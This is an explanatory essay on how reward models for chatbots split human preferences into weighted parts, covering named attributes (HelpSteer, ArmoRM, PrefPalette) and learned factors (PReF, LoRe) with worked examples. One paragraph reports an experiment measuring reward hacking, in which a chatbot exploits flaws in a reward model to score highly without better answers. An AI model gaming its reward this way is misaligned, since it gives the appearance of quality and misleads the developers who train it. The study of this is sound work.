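# Named attributes and learned latent factors as bases for decomposing human preferences

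## What does it mean to split a preference into parts?

A reward model is a program that scores a response to a prompt. The score, called the reward, is meant to track how much people prefer that response. Developers train chatbots to produce responses with high rewards, so chatbots tend to write more of whatever raises the reward. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number without showing how it arose. But people usually like a response for more than one reason. For example, it may be both correct and short, and people differ in how much they care about each. Decomposing a preference means writing the reward as a sum of parts, each with a weight for how much it counts.

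The parts may be attributes that someone named in advance, such as correctness or verbosity, or factors that an algorithm extracts from people's recorded choices. Both approaches produce the same kind of equation.

### From choices to rewards

Preference data usually consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey of methods for training language models on human data, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out that asking people to write the ideal response instead is too expensive at scale and demanding for people, who are often better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a good one.

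A choice isn't a number, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which people have since used to rank sports teams and consumer products (chess ratings are the same model on a different scale). It assumes that each response has a reward r, and that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

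P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of +1 gives 0.73, and a difference of +3 gives 0.95. To fit a reward model, an algorithm adjusts it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. It does this by maximising the sum of log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over all the comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

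Under the formula, adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no prediction, so only differences between rewards matter. Choices are also noisy in this model. Someone whose reward for A is 1 higher than for B will still pick B about a quarter of the time, so a single surprising choice is weak evidence about what that person wants.

Developers don't have to use the Bradley–Terry rule. Sun and van der Schaar note that developers have traditionally adopted it on heuristic grounds. They also note that a simple classifier that sorts responses into preferred and not preferred can rank them correctly too, often with better results when the choices are noisy. But the Bradley–Terry rule suits a weighted sum well, because the difference between two sums is itself a sum of differences.

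### The additive form

Write x for the prompt and y for the response. The additive form of the reward is

r(x, y) = w₁·s₁(x, y) + w₂·s₂(x, y) + … + w_K·s_K(x, y)

Each s is a component score, a number for how the response fares in one respect, and each w is the weight on that component. The K component scores together make up the basis, a word from linear algebra for a set of building blocks from which one makes everything else by weighting and adding. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

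P(A chosen over B) = σ(w₁·[s₁(A) − s₁(B)] + … + w_K·[s_K(A) − s_K(B)])

Suppose we score two responses to the same prompt on two components, correctness and brevity. Response A is correct but wordy, so it scores 3 on correctness and 1 on brevity. Response B scores 2 on correctness and 3 on brevity. Subtracting B's scores from A's gives (1, −2). Ana puts a weight of 2 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity. Ben puts 0.5 on correctness and 1 on brevity.

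| | Weights (correctness, brevity) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 0.5) | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Ben | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Ana's difference is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = +1, and Ben's is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.5. They agree that A is more correct and B is shorter. They disagree only about how much correctness and brevity matter, so in the additive form they have different weights but the same attribute scores.

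Now suppose nobody recorded who made each choice. If Ana and Ben judge this pair equally often, A wins about 46 times in 100, and a reward model with a single reward for everyone fits best when the difference is about −0.17. Its prediction is then close to a coin flip, which is poor for Ana and worse for Ben. In the pooled data, their disagreement would look like noise.

The additive form is much older than chatbots and comes from multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis for choices where one option is better in some respects and worse in others, such as between a job with more pay and one with more holiday. The standard treatment, *Decisions with multiple objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993; first published in 1976), describes how a confused decision maker can systematically probe their own feelings in order to choose. Roughly, an analyst lists the attributes, works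 out how much the decision maker values different levels of each one, asks about trade-offs between them to get the weights, and adds up the weighted values. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) includes cases on choosing sites for airports and power plants, and on medical treatment.

The theory also gives a condition under which the parts can be added up. Suppose one lottery gives an even chance of an answer that is correct and brief or one that is wrong and long. A second gives an even chance of an answer that is correct and long or one that is wrong and brief. In both lotteries, the probability of a correct answer is one half, and so is the probability of a brief one. An additive utility function represents a person's preferences between lotteries if and only if those preferences depend only on the separate probabilities of each attribute, and not on how the attributes occur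 together.

Someone who likes a correct answer to be brief, but considers a wrong answer worthless at any length, would fail the test. They should prefer the first lottery, because there brevity always comes with correctness. Brevity has no fixed value to add for this person, since its value depends on whether the answer is correct. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to the measurement theory behind multiple-criteria decisions, treats the additive model as central but also reviews models that drop additivity.

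A simple fix is to add a third component that is high only when a response is both brief and correct. The sum can then represent the preference. So additivity restricts a model less than it might seem to, provided the basis contains the right components, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing them.

A weight also means little without the scale of its component. If we double every correctness score and halve Ana's weight on correctness, the predictions stay the same. Her weights of 2 and 0.5 therefore mean that one point of correctness counts as much to her as four points of brevity on these scales, not that she cares four times as much about correctness in any absolute sense.

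### Whose weights, and for which prompt

Keeney and Raiffa's analyst typically works with one decision maker on one decision, but a chatbot has many users with all sorts of questions. Sun and van der Schaar observe that preferences vary across users, tasks and deployment settings, so a single reward for everyone may fit particular people badly.

The example above puts all of the variation between people. Each person u has their own weights, the component scores are common to everyone, and the reward becomes

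r_u(x, y) = w_(u,1)·s₁(x, y) + … + w_(u,K)·s_K(x, y)

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) starts from this form, with components estimated from people's choices. In this form, Ana's weights are the same whether she asks about a film or a tax return.

Weights may also vary by prompt. Ben likes short answers in general, but if he asks what dose of a medicine is safe, he might well switch to weights of (2, 0.5). For that prompt he would choose the more correct response with probability 0.73, as Ana does. A model whose weights depend only on the prompt could represent this switch, but not a disagreement between Ana and Ben about the same question. One could let the weights depend on both the prompt and the person, but that would mean estimating many more weights from the same data.

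The two sorts of variation are easy to confuse. If Ana mostly asks medical questions and Ben mostly asks trivia, their records will look as if they have different values, even if they would agree about every prompt. Telling these cases apart requires several people to judge the same responses to the same prompt, ideally with many judgments from each person.

### What the data record

Most of this is out of reach if the data don't identify the rater, the person who made each judgment. Two public datasets do.

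*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries held with 21 language models, often about values or controversial topics. Participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous ID and the participant's survey profile.

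*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, the annotator chose one of four responses. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same set of responses.

(Eldagla and colleagues describe Community Alignment as a study with 15,000 participants, but that figure belongs to a separate survey in the same paper by Zhang and colleagues.)

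When several annotators respond to the same prompt, an analyst can hold the prompt fixed and compare the people. In PRISM the participants wrote their own prompts, so people and prompts mostly vary together. Kirk and colleagues did find some natural overlap. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and in clusters like this people still differed in what they preferred. That is some reason to think that the variation between people does not come only from what they ask about. The datasets also differ in how much data they have on each person, with a median of 6 conversations per participant in PRISM and 26 per annotator in Community Alignment.

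The responses on offer also limit what an analyst can learn. If two responses are equally brief, the brevity term in the formula is zero, and the choice between them gives no information about how much weight anyone puts on brevity. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the language model only ever writes secular replies, no number of comparisons will show which kind each person prefers.

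They found this to be common. When they drew four responses independently from a model, at least one leaned towards traditional rather than secular values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking for four responses at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values, raised the figure to 60%. They used this method to generate responses for Community Alignment, so its annotators had more varied options than usual.

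We also have to decide what people should report, because a bare choice is very weak evidence. If we ignore noise, Ana's choice of A over B implies only that her weight on correctness is more than twice her weight on brevity, because the difference between the responses is (1, −2). Weights of (2, 0.5), (10, 1) and (1, 0) all fit. Even this inference assumes that someone has scored both responses on correctness and brevity. Without those scores, the components are unknown as well as the weights.

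A slider rating of a whole response adds some information about how strongly a person prefers it. Kirk and colleagues chose sliders partly because one can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. They concede that sliders demand more of people and add noise, and that scores are harder to compare between people, since Ana's 80 might mean the same as Ben's 60. An overall rating also doesn't show which qualities of the response led the person to give it.

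An attribute rating, by contrast, is a judgment of one named quality, and some datasets have raters score every response on a fixed list of them. PRISM used a lighter version, in which participants rated after each conversation how their favourite model had performed on statements such as "The response was well-written", and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. In the survey they took before talking to any model, they had also said how important these qualities were to them in general. Those answers correlated only weakly with their ratings after the conversations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that features of the conversations, the models or the task may be responsible, but the weak correlation is still a reason for caution about the decision analyst's method of asking people for their weights directly.

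One way to get the components is to list them first, for example correctness and brevity, then score the responses on each and fit only the weights. Every component then has a name from the start, but the model leaves out any quality that nobody listed. If Ana also cares about warmth, her choices will look noisier than they are, or her weight on correctness will partly reflect her liking for warmth because the warm responses happened to be correct. The other way is to estimate the components together with the weights, by searching a language model's internal representation of the responses for whatever best accounts for people's choices. Nobody then has to think of warmth in advance, but each component is an unlabeled column of numbers, and someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, it represents.

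## How is a reward built from named attributes?

With a named basis, someone chooses the attributes before any fitting starts. Developers then need ratings of many responses on each attribute, a model that predicts those ratings for new responses, and weights that combine the predictions into one reward.

### Rating responses on a list

NVIDIA has published two datasets for building a reward from named attributes. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. These include correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence (consistency and clarity), complexity (intellectual depth, from text that anyone with basic language skills could write to text that needs an expert), and verbosity (the amount of detail).

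The fifth attribute, helpfulness, rates the response as a whole. The team used it to check the other four attributes, and found that their ratings together accounted for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. The remaining 27% is some mixture of noise, effects that a weighted sum can't express, and qualities that raters cared about but the list left out.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second dataset, kept the attributes and the scale but put much more effort into rating each response. At least three annotators from a pool of about 1,000 rated every response, and two more rated it if the first three were more than two points apart on helpfulness. The team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best, then dropped the prompts where annotators still differed by more than two points. In all, they discarded about half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 responses to 10,681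 prompts. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a measure where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

Filtering annotations for agreement makes the training data cleaner. But HelpSteer2 acknowledges that annotators can disagree because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings, and the filter removes both kinds of disagreement. The additive form needs one score per attribute that holds for everyone, and HelpSteer2 has such scores partly because the filter removed ratings from people who saw a response differently.

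Language models can do the rating more cheaply. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 rate 255,864 responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They defined each score, showed GPT-4 four responses to the same prompt at once, and asked for a reason with every score. The HelpSteer team object that such ratings are hard to trust if nobody checks them against human ones, and that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models.

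Cui and colleagues also collected an overall score for each response, which allows a rough test of whether scoring separate aspects helps. Across four datasets, a reward model trained on the average of the four aspect scores predicted human choices correctly 71.0% of the time, against 69.9% for one trained on the overall scores. Most of that small gap came from a single dataset, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. The gap may have little to do with the aspects themselves, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores one response at a time but saw four responses together when scoring aspects, which Cui and colleagues concede may have made the aspect scores more consistent.

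### Turning ratings into a reward

Ratings carry more information than choices. If one pair of responses is rated 1 and 5, and another 2 and 3, a comparison records only that the second response won each time. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between rewards for the same prompt matter, so a response with a reward of 4 is not necessarily better than a response to another prompt with a reward of 2. HelpSteer2 argues that a model trained to predict ratings on a fixed scale avoids this problem.

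Their own reward model works as follows. A large language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, the vector of numbers by which it represents the text. A linear layer then computes five weighted sums of those numbers, one for each attribute, and training adjusts the whole model to make the squared differences between its predictions and the human ratings as small as possible. To train chatbots, the team combined the predictions with fixed weights:

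reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose two responses both score 3 on helpfulness and 4 on coherence, but one scores 4 on correctness and the other 2. Their rewards are 6.95 and 5.35. The difference of 1.6 comes entirely from correctness, since complexity and verbosity have a weight of zero.

The team chose these weights because they best separated the better response from the worse one on the prompts in RewardBench, a public test of reward models. No user or annotator supplied them. This is a reasonable way to get a working reward, but it makes a high RewardBench score weaker evidence that the weights are right.

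### ArmoRM, step by step

Fixed weights are also the same for every prompt, but safety should presumably count for more when someone asks about explosives than when they ask about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights depend on the prompt.

They took 19 attributes, which they call objectives, from eight existing datasets. HelpSteer supplied its five, and UltraFeedback supplied its four aspects and its overall score. A dataset of rated code supplied five more, such as readability and style, and another supplied one for whether a response was safe. Three datasets each supplied one general score, and the eighth, on mathematics, added examples for UltraFeedback's instruction-following attribute. They rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They kept similar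 attributes separate, such as correctness in HelpSteer and truthfulness in UltraFeedback, because different judges had rated them under different rules. No response had ratings on all 19 attributes, so the fitting skipped missing ratings.

The next step was to predict the ratings. The team started from a Bradley–Terry reward model that four of them had built earlier, with other colleagues, on Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They froze this backbone, meaning that they left its parameters alone, and fitted only a linear regression on top:

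s_k(x, y) = a_k · f(x, y)

Here f(x, y) is the embedding of the prompt and response, and a_k is a list of coefficients for attribute k, chosen to minimise the squared error against the ratings. Each named attribute is therefore a direction in the embedding space of a model already trained to predict preferences. Once the embeddings are stored, the fit can run on an ordinary processor.

Most of the 19 scores turned out to be highly correlated with verbosity, so a sum of them with positive weights would favour long responses. ArmoRM corrects for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score:

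s′_k = s_k − λ_k · s_verbosity

The team chose λ_k so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity. The calculation is easiest to follow with the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The covariance of the adjusted score with verbosity is Cov(s_k, s_verbosity) − λ_k · Var(s_verbosity), and setting this to zero gives

λ_k = Cov(s_k, s_verbosity) / Var(s_verbosity)

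If the helpfulness and verbosity scores each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6, then λ_k is 0.6, and the covariance between adjusted helpfulness and verbosity is 0.6 − 0.6 × 1 = 0. A response that is one standard deviation above average on both scores has an adjusted helpfulness of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. An equally helpful response that is one standard deviation less verbose than average gets 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

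ArmoRM uses the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values. Subtracting verbosity changes the ranks in a way that depends on the data, so this simple formula no longer applies, but the aim is still to remove the correlation with length. The team computed the correlations on UltraFeedback, and some correlation with length may return on other kinds of text. The penalty also lowers the scores of padded answers and of any long answers that score well because they contain more of what the person needed.

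Finally, a small neural network called the gating network sets the weights. It reads the embedding of the prompt alone and produces 19 numbers, which a softmax function turns into weights g₁(x) to g₁₉(x) that are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

r(x, y) = g₁(x) · s′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · s′₁₉(x, y)

Suppose there are only two components, safety and helpfulness. A cautious response scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, and a blunt one scores 0.2 and 0.8. If the network assigns weights of 0.7 to safety and 0.3 to helpfulness based on the prompt, the cautious response gets a reward of 0.75 and the blunt one gets 0.38. If it assigns weights of 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the rewards are 0.45 and 0.74, so the blunt response ranks higher.

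The gating weights can't be negative, so the gating network can't count verbosity against a response, and the penalty has to be applied before gating. When the sum is multiplied out, each attribute adds −g_k(x) · λ_k to the weight on verbosity. For example, an attribute with a gating weight of 0.5 and a λ of 0.6 adds −0.3. These negative contributions can't be seen from the gating weights alone.

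The team trained the gating network on pairwise choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with the backbone and the regression frozen. They also multiplied the reward by an adjustable number, which started at 100. Attribute scores run roughly from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1, so two rewards will rarely differ by much more than 1. Under the formula, a difference of 1 gives a probability of only 0.73 that the response with the higher reward is preferred. After multiplication by 100, a difference of 0.03 gives a probability of 0.95.

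ArmoRM's weights vary by prompt but not by person, so two people who ask the same question get the same weights.

### Did the names improve the predictions?

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone. RewardBench measures the percentage of pairs in each category for which a model gives the better response the higher reward. The score is the average of these percentages, with the last category given half weight.

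| Category | ArmoRM | Bradley–Terry backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior Sets | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

Other models have since surpassed these results. In the same paper's comparison, a 340-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 scored slightly higher, at 89.3. Under the HelpSteer2 team's scoring, which leaves out the Prior Sets category, that model led the benchmark in June 2024 with 92.0, against 90.8 for ArmoRM. Later that year, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added pairwise choices to the HelpSteer2 ratings, allowing the first comparison of Bradley–Terry training and regression on matched data. The paper then combined the two methods in a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

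The 5.4-point gap between ArmoRM and its backbone is weak evidence for named attributes, because too much else changed. ArmoRM's regression used hundreds of thousands of extra ratings. Its gating network learned from ten datasets of choices, including 80,000 pairs from a project on checking mathematical reasoning step by step, and ArmoRM's gains were large in the Reasoning category. With or without named components, the gating network can also adapt the reward to the prompt in ways that a single linear layer can't. Another Llama-3 8B model, which compares two responses directly and has no named attributes, scored 85.7.

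Wang, Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with 19 unnamed components, such as directions an algorithm finds in the same embedding. Using the same gating network and data for both sets would isolate the effect of the names. It's also unclear how much of the basis represents specific attributes, since four of the 19 components are general scores like "overall quality". If the gating network gives those scores much of the weight, the decomposition explains little.

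### Training a single score and named scores together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one language model to produce both a single score and a list of attribute scores. One linear layer, or head, learns the single score from pairwise choices, and a second learns the attribute scores from ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two errors. Unlike in ArmoRM, it also adjusts the underlying language model, so both kinds of data shape the embedding that the heads share.

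With 40,000 pairwise choices and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the attribute head on Mistral 7B rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench, and the single-score head on a smaller model rose from 64.2 to 71.0. An 8-billion-parameter version with an ArmoRM-style gating network matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using about 20,000 rated responses, compared with about 585,000 for ArmoRM. (The paper lists a lower safety score for ArmoRM than the table above, so its overall score is 90.4 rather than 90.8.) The two models started from different versions of Llama and used different choice data, so joint training may not explain the whole reduction in rated responses.

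Another experiment tested for reward hacking, in which a chatbot finds ways to get high rewards without giving better responses. The team generated up to 405 responses to a prompt, kept the one their reward model scored highest, and had a larger reward model judge it as a stand-in for people. A longer search will find responses that exploit any flaws in the first model. For this experiment, the team used attribute ratings only for responses already in the choice data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. The jointly trained single score was less prone to reward hacking than one trained on choices alone. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models did worse than the score trained on choices alone, apparently because the attribute model was weak.

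This is better evidence than ArmoRM's that attribute ratings contain useful information that choices lack, although the judge was another reward model rather than a person. It is weaker support for decomposition, because the score that became more robust was the single, unnamed one.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain why the single score benefits. Under certain assumptions, including that the single score and the attribute ratings are positively related overall, the average attribute score is at least c times the single score minus a constant ε. A higher single score therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average attribute score. But a response with a higher single score may still have a lower average than another response, especially if ε is large. A response with a high average can also score poorly on one attribute.

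### Attributes without raters

HelpSteer relied on people to rate every attribute, and UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) uses no ratings. It covers 19 attributes, nine of which describe style and manner, such as formality, humour and empathy. The other ten are basic human values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, security and achievement.

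For each attribute, such as formality, a large language model rewrites a Reddit comment at several levels of that attribute, with instructions to keep everything else the same. The team calls these rewrites counterfactuals. Nobody has to score them, because the requested level serves as the label. A small model for each attribute then learns from pairs of rewrites using the Bradley–Terry formula, predicting, for example, which rewrite is more formal instead of which is preferred.

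A preference model combines the 19 small models to predict which of two comments got more net votes in a given Reddit community. Its weights vary with the context, and averaging them over a community gives a profile of that community. The profiles look sensible, with verbosity mattering most in a forum where historians answer questions and sarcasm in one for stories about malicious compliance. Because the weights are always positive, they show how much the model uses an attribute but not whether the community likes it.

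Across 45 communities, PrefPalette predicted preferences correctly 84.9% of the time, against 57.9% for GPT-4o. The paper's abstract describes this difference of 27 percentage points as a 46.6% improvement, which is the relative gain. But GPT-4o wasn't trained on these communities' votes. A model trained on them without attributes reached 83.7%, so the attributes added about 1.2 points. Style attributes alone gave 84.5% and values alone 84.4%, which suggests that the choice between them matters little.

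PrefPalette also departs from the additive form. It adds the small attribute models' internal representations, rather than their scores, to its own representation of the comment, so information can reach the prediction without passing through any named attribute. During training the team gradually switches the attribute models off, and the finished model runs without them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the attributes directly against human annotations. A comment rewritten to show more empathy may well also become longer or more polite, whatever the instructions.

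### When the list leaves something out

If the reward depends only on the named scores, it misses anything the list of attributes leaves out. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested how much this matters for programs that turn text into images. Nine people had rated each of about 5,000 images for how satisfied they were with it. One reward model learned these overall ratings directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, photorealistic or faithful to the objects in the prompt, and then combined them in a weighted sum.

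The direct model predicted held-out ratings better and needed fewer labels. But this advantage disappeared when the team asked people to compare images that the two kinds of model had picked. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest of the cases.

The team then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule based on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A model that used these three attributes beat the direct one. Adding more attributes to the three helped little, and a model that used only attributes outside the rule did far worse. In this study, named attributes made learning more accurate only when the researchers knew what the judgments depended on, which nobody knows in advance with real people.

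The first result has other possible explanations. The attribute scores came from AI models, so they may have been poor measures of what people saw. The weighted sum may also have been too simple. The study concerns images, so it doesn't show that attribute ratings fail for text. But I expect the problem of the missing attribute to affect text too, because it comes from the bottleneck rather than from the images.

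### What a list costs, and who writes it

Each annotator in HelpSteer2 gave ten ratings per prompt, five for each of two responses, whereas a simple comparison would have needed one choice. With three annotators per response, the finished dataset is based on about 320,000 ratings, and the team discarded roughly as many again. When Collins and colleagues timed their annotators, an overall comparison of two images took 53 seconds on average. Comparing them on eight separate attributes took 186 seconds in total, including 56 for distortion and 13 for whether an image was funny. Annotators were unsure more than half the time for most of the attributes, which means much of that effort yielded little information.

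Ratings from a language model reduce the cost, and synthetic rewrites reduce it further, but someone still has to write the list of attributes. In every project here, a research team wrote it. NVIDIA's team chose their attributes after an earlier dataset, with ratings for quality, creativity and humour, had produced a chatbot that was sometimes inaccurate, incoherent or long-winded. They included complexity because they reasoned that people tend to trust experts, and they say the list is not exhaustive. ArmoRM's list was shaped by which datasets were available, so it has five attributes for computer code and one for safety. Annotators applied the definitions they were given, and the chatbots' eventual users had no part in choosing those definitions.

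## How is a basis learned from comparisons alone?

An algorithm can extract components from recorded choices in two ways. It can take a table of which rater chose what and look for patterns in how the raters differ, or it can ignore the raters and look for patterns in how chosen responses differ from rejected ones. These methods can give very different results, although people often treat them as versions of the same thing because both produce component scores and weights. For example, if every rater had exactly the same tastes, the table of raters would need only one component, but the differences between responses would still vary in thousands of directions.

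### Factorising a table of raters

Suppose that in each of three pairs, one response is more correct and the other is briefer. Ana always picks the more correct response and Ben always picks the briefer one. We write +1 when someone picks the response listed first and −1 when they pick the second. If the more correct response comes first, second and first, the table looks like this:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
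|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | −1 | +1 | −1 |

One number per person and one per pair are enough to reconstruct the comparisons. If Ana is assigned +1, Ben −1, and the three pairs +1, −1 and +1, multiplying each person's number by each pair's number gives that person's choices. The person's number is a weight on a component, and the pair's number is the difference between its two items' scores on that component. The input doesn't name correctness or brevity, but the component the algorithm finds is the contrast between them, because that is what separates Ana from Ben.

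If a fourth pair contains a rude reply and a polite one, and both people choose the polite one, the first component can't account for this column, because it always gives Ana and Ben opposite signs. The table needs a second component, with the same weight for both. If Ana and Ben also both prefer good spelling, politeness and spelling will share that second component, because the components can only separate qualities that people weight differently.

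### PReF, step by step

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots with a method called PReF. PReF uses the additive form with separate weights for each person, so the probability that a person chooses A over B is σ(w·d). Here d lists the differences between A's and B's scores on the J components, and w·d is the sum of those differences, each multiplied by the person's weight for that component.

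A small language model computes the J component scores from the text of the prompt and response, so the learned basis also applies to responses that no rater has seen.

The difficulty is that the weights and the scores are both unknown, and the formula multiplies them together. If we knew the scores, finding the weights would be easy, and the reverse is also true. When an algorithm searches for both at once, it can get stuck in many different poor solutions, depending on where it starts. PReF therefore fits the basis in three steps:

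1. A singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies a starting point. This standard operation rewrites a table as a sum of layers, each made by multiplying one number per row by one number per column, as in the example above. PReF keeps the J largest layers. For a table of 84 raters and 100 pairs with J = 8, this replaces 8,400 entries with 1,472 numbers. The SVD treats each recorded choice as a noisy measurement of a probability, so the result is only a rough guess.
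2. The language model learns to reproduce the pairs' numbers from the text of the responses.
3. The algorithm adjusts the language model and the raters' weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the third step, PReF also subtracts a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Without it, the choices wouldn't determine the scale of the weights and scores. More generally, any invertible mixing of the components leaves the predictions unchanged if the weights change to match. The team found that without the penalty, either the weights or the scores tended to become very large, which hurt performance. Results across ten random seeds also varied more when the team removed either the penalty or the SVD start.

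For a new user, PReF keeps the component scores fixed and estimates only the J weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which maximises

Σ log σ(w·d) − (β/2)·(w₁² + … + w_J²)

where the sum runs over the user's answers, d is the list of score differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and β sets the size of the penalty. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would favour enormous weights, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.) The problem has a single best solution. After only a few answers, the penalty keeps the weights close to zero, which amounts to assuming that the user has no strong preferences until their choices show otherwise.

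PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, it works out which weights are still plausible, then looks for a pair of responses for which those weights give the most different predictions. Suppose there are two components, correctness and brevity, and Ana has answered one question in which the responses differed by (1, −2). Her answer gives some information about how she trades correctness against brevity. The most informative next pair differs in proportion to (2, 1), so one response is both more correct and briefer. This direction is at right angles to the first, so Ana's first answer did not constrain her weights along it. In the team's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

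In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that existing factorisation methods estimate a single set of weights for each user from scarce data. They instead represent each user by a probability distribution. The objection partly applies to PReF, which accounts for uncertainty when choosing questions but scores responses with a single best estimate.

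### Simulated users and real volunteers

PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses, and few datasets have this, so the first set of experiments used simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues listed seven attributes with two sides each: length (verbose or concise), formality, humour, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence, and how engaging a response is. Each simulated user likes one side of two attributes, for example concise and formal responses. There are 21 ways to pick two attributes and four ways to pick their sides, which gives 84 users. GPT-4o played each user and judged the same 100 pairs, each in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first response.

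PRISM's raters rarely judged the same responses, so PReF used GPT-4o to simulate them from their survey profiles, with 50 simulated participants judging each pair. PReF's PRISM results are therefore based on about 110,000 simulated judgments.

Sharing a basis across users reduced the amount of data needed in these experiments. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full performance, and PReF reached the same level with about one twenty-fifth of the data.

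The team then tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. (The appendix gives results for 25 participants, without explaining the difference.) Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 answers to estimate the person's weights. The other 15 comparisons were between a GPT-4o response and a revision of it, which PReF had picked for that person from a large pool of revisions in different styles. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some almost always chose it, while others were close to indifferent.

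This result is encouraging given 15 answers per person, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal weights. Every personalised response had also been revised an extra time and then selected from many candidates. A fairer control would be a revision selected using the average user's weights or another volunteer's. If people liked those revisions just as much, the personal weights would have contributed nothing.

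The study also provides little evidence about whether an algorithm can discover what people care about, because the eight components came from the simulated data. The fitting used no labels, but seven named attributes had determined every choice in that data, so at best the algorithm could recover the list the researchers had already written.

An alternative to learning a user's preferences from comparisons is to tell a chatbot what the user likes. In the PRISM simulation, instructions that participants had written for themselves produced responses that beat the default 61.9% of the time, compared with 80.2% for PReF after ten answers. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports a less favourable result for learned rewards: a simple baseline that adapts a language model through examples in its prompt outperformed published personalisation methods when judged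 on the whole process of adapting to a user. The paper also criticises work in this area, including PReF, for relying on how well a reward model ranks responses, since a better ranking may not lead to better responses.

### LoRe and weights that add up to one

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea, which recommender systems have long used to predict what one person will like from other people's ratings. An existing reward model turns each prompt and response into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. LoRe keeps that model frozen and learns a linear layer that converts the embedding into a few component scores. It fits the layer and each rater's weights on those scores together, using the Bradley–Terry formula and counting each rater equally however many comparisons they made. For a new user, it keeps the layer fixed and estimates only that user's weights, as PReF does.

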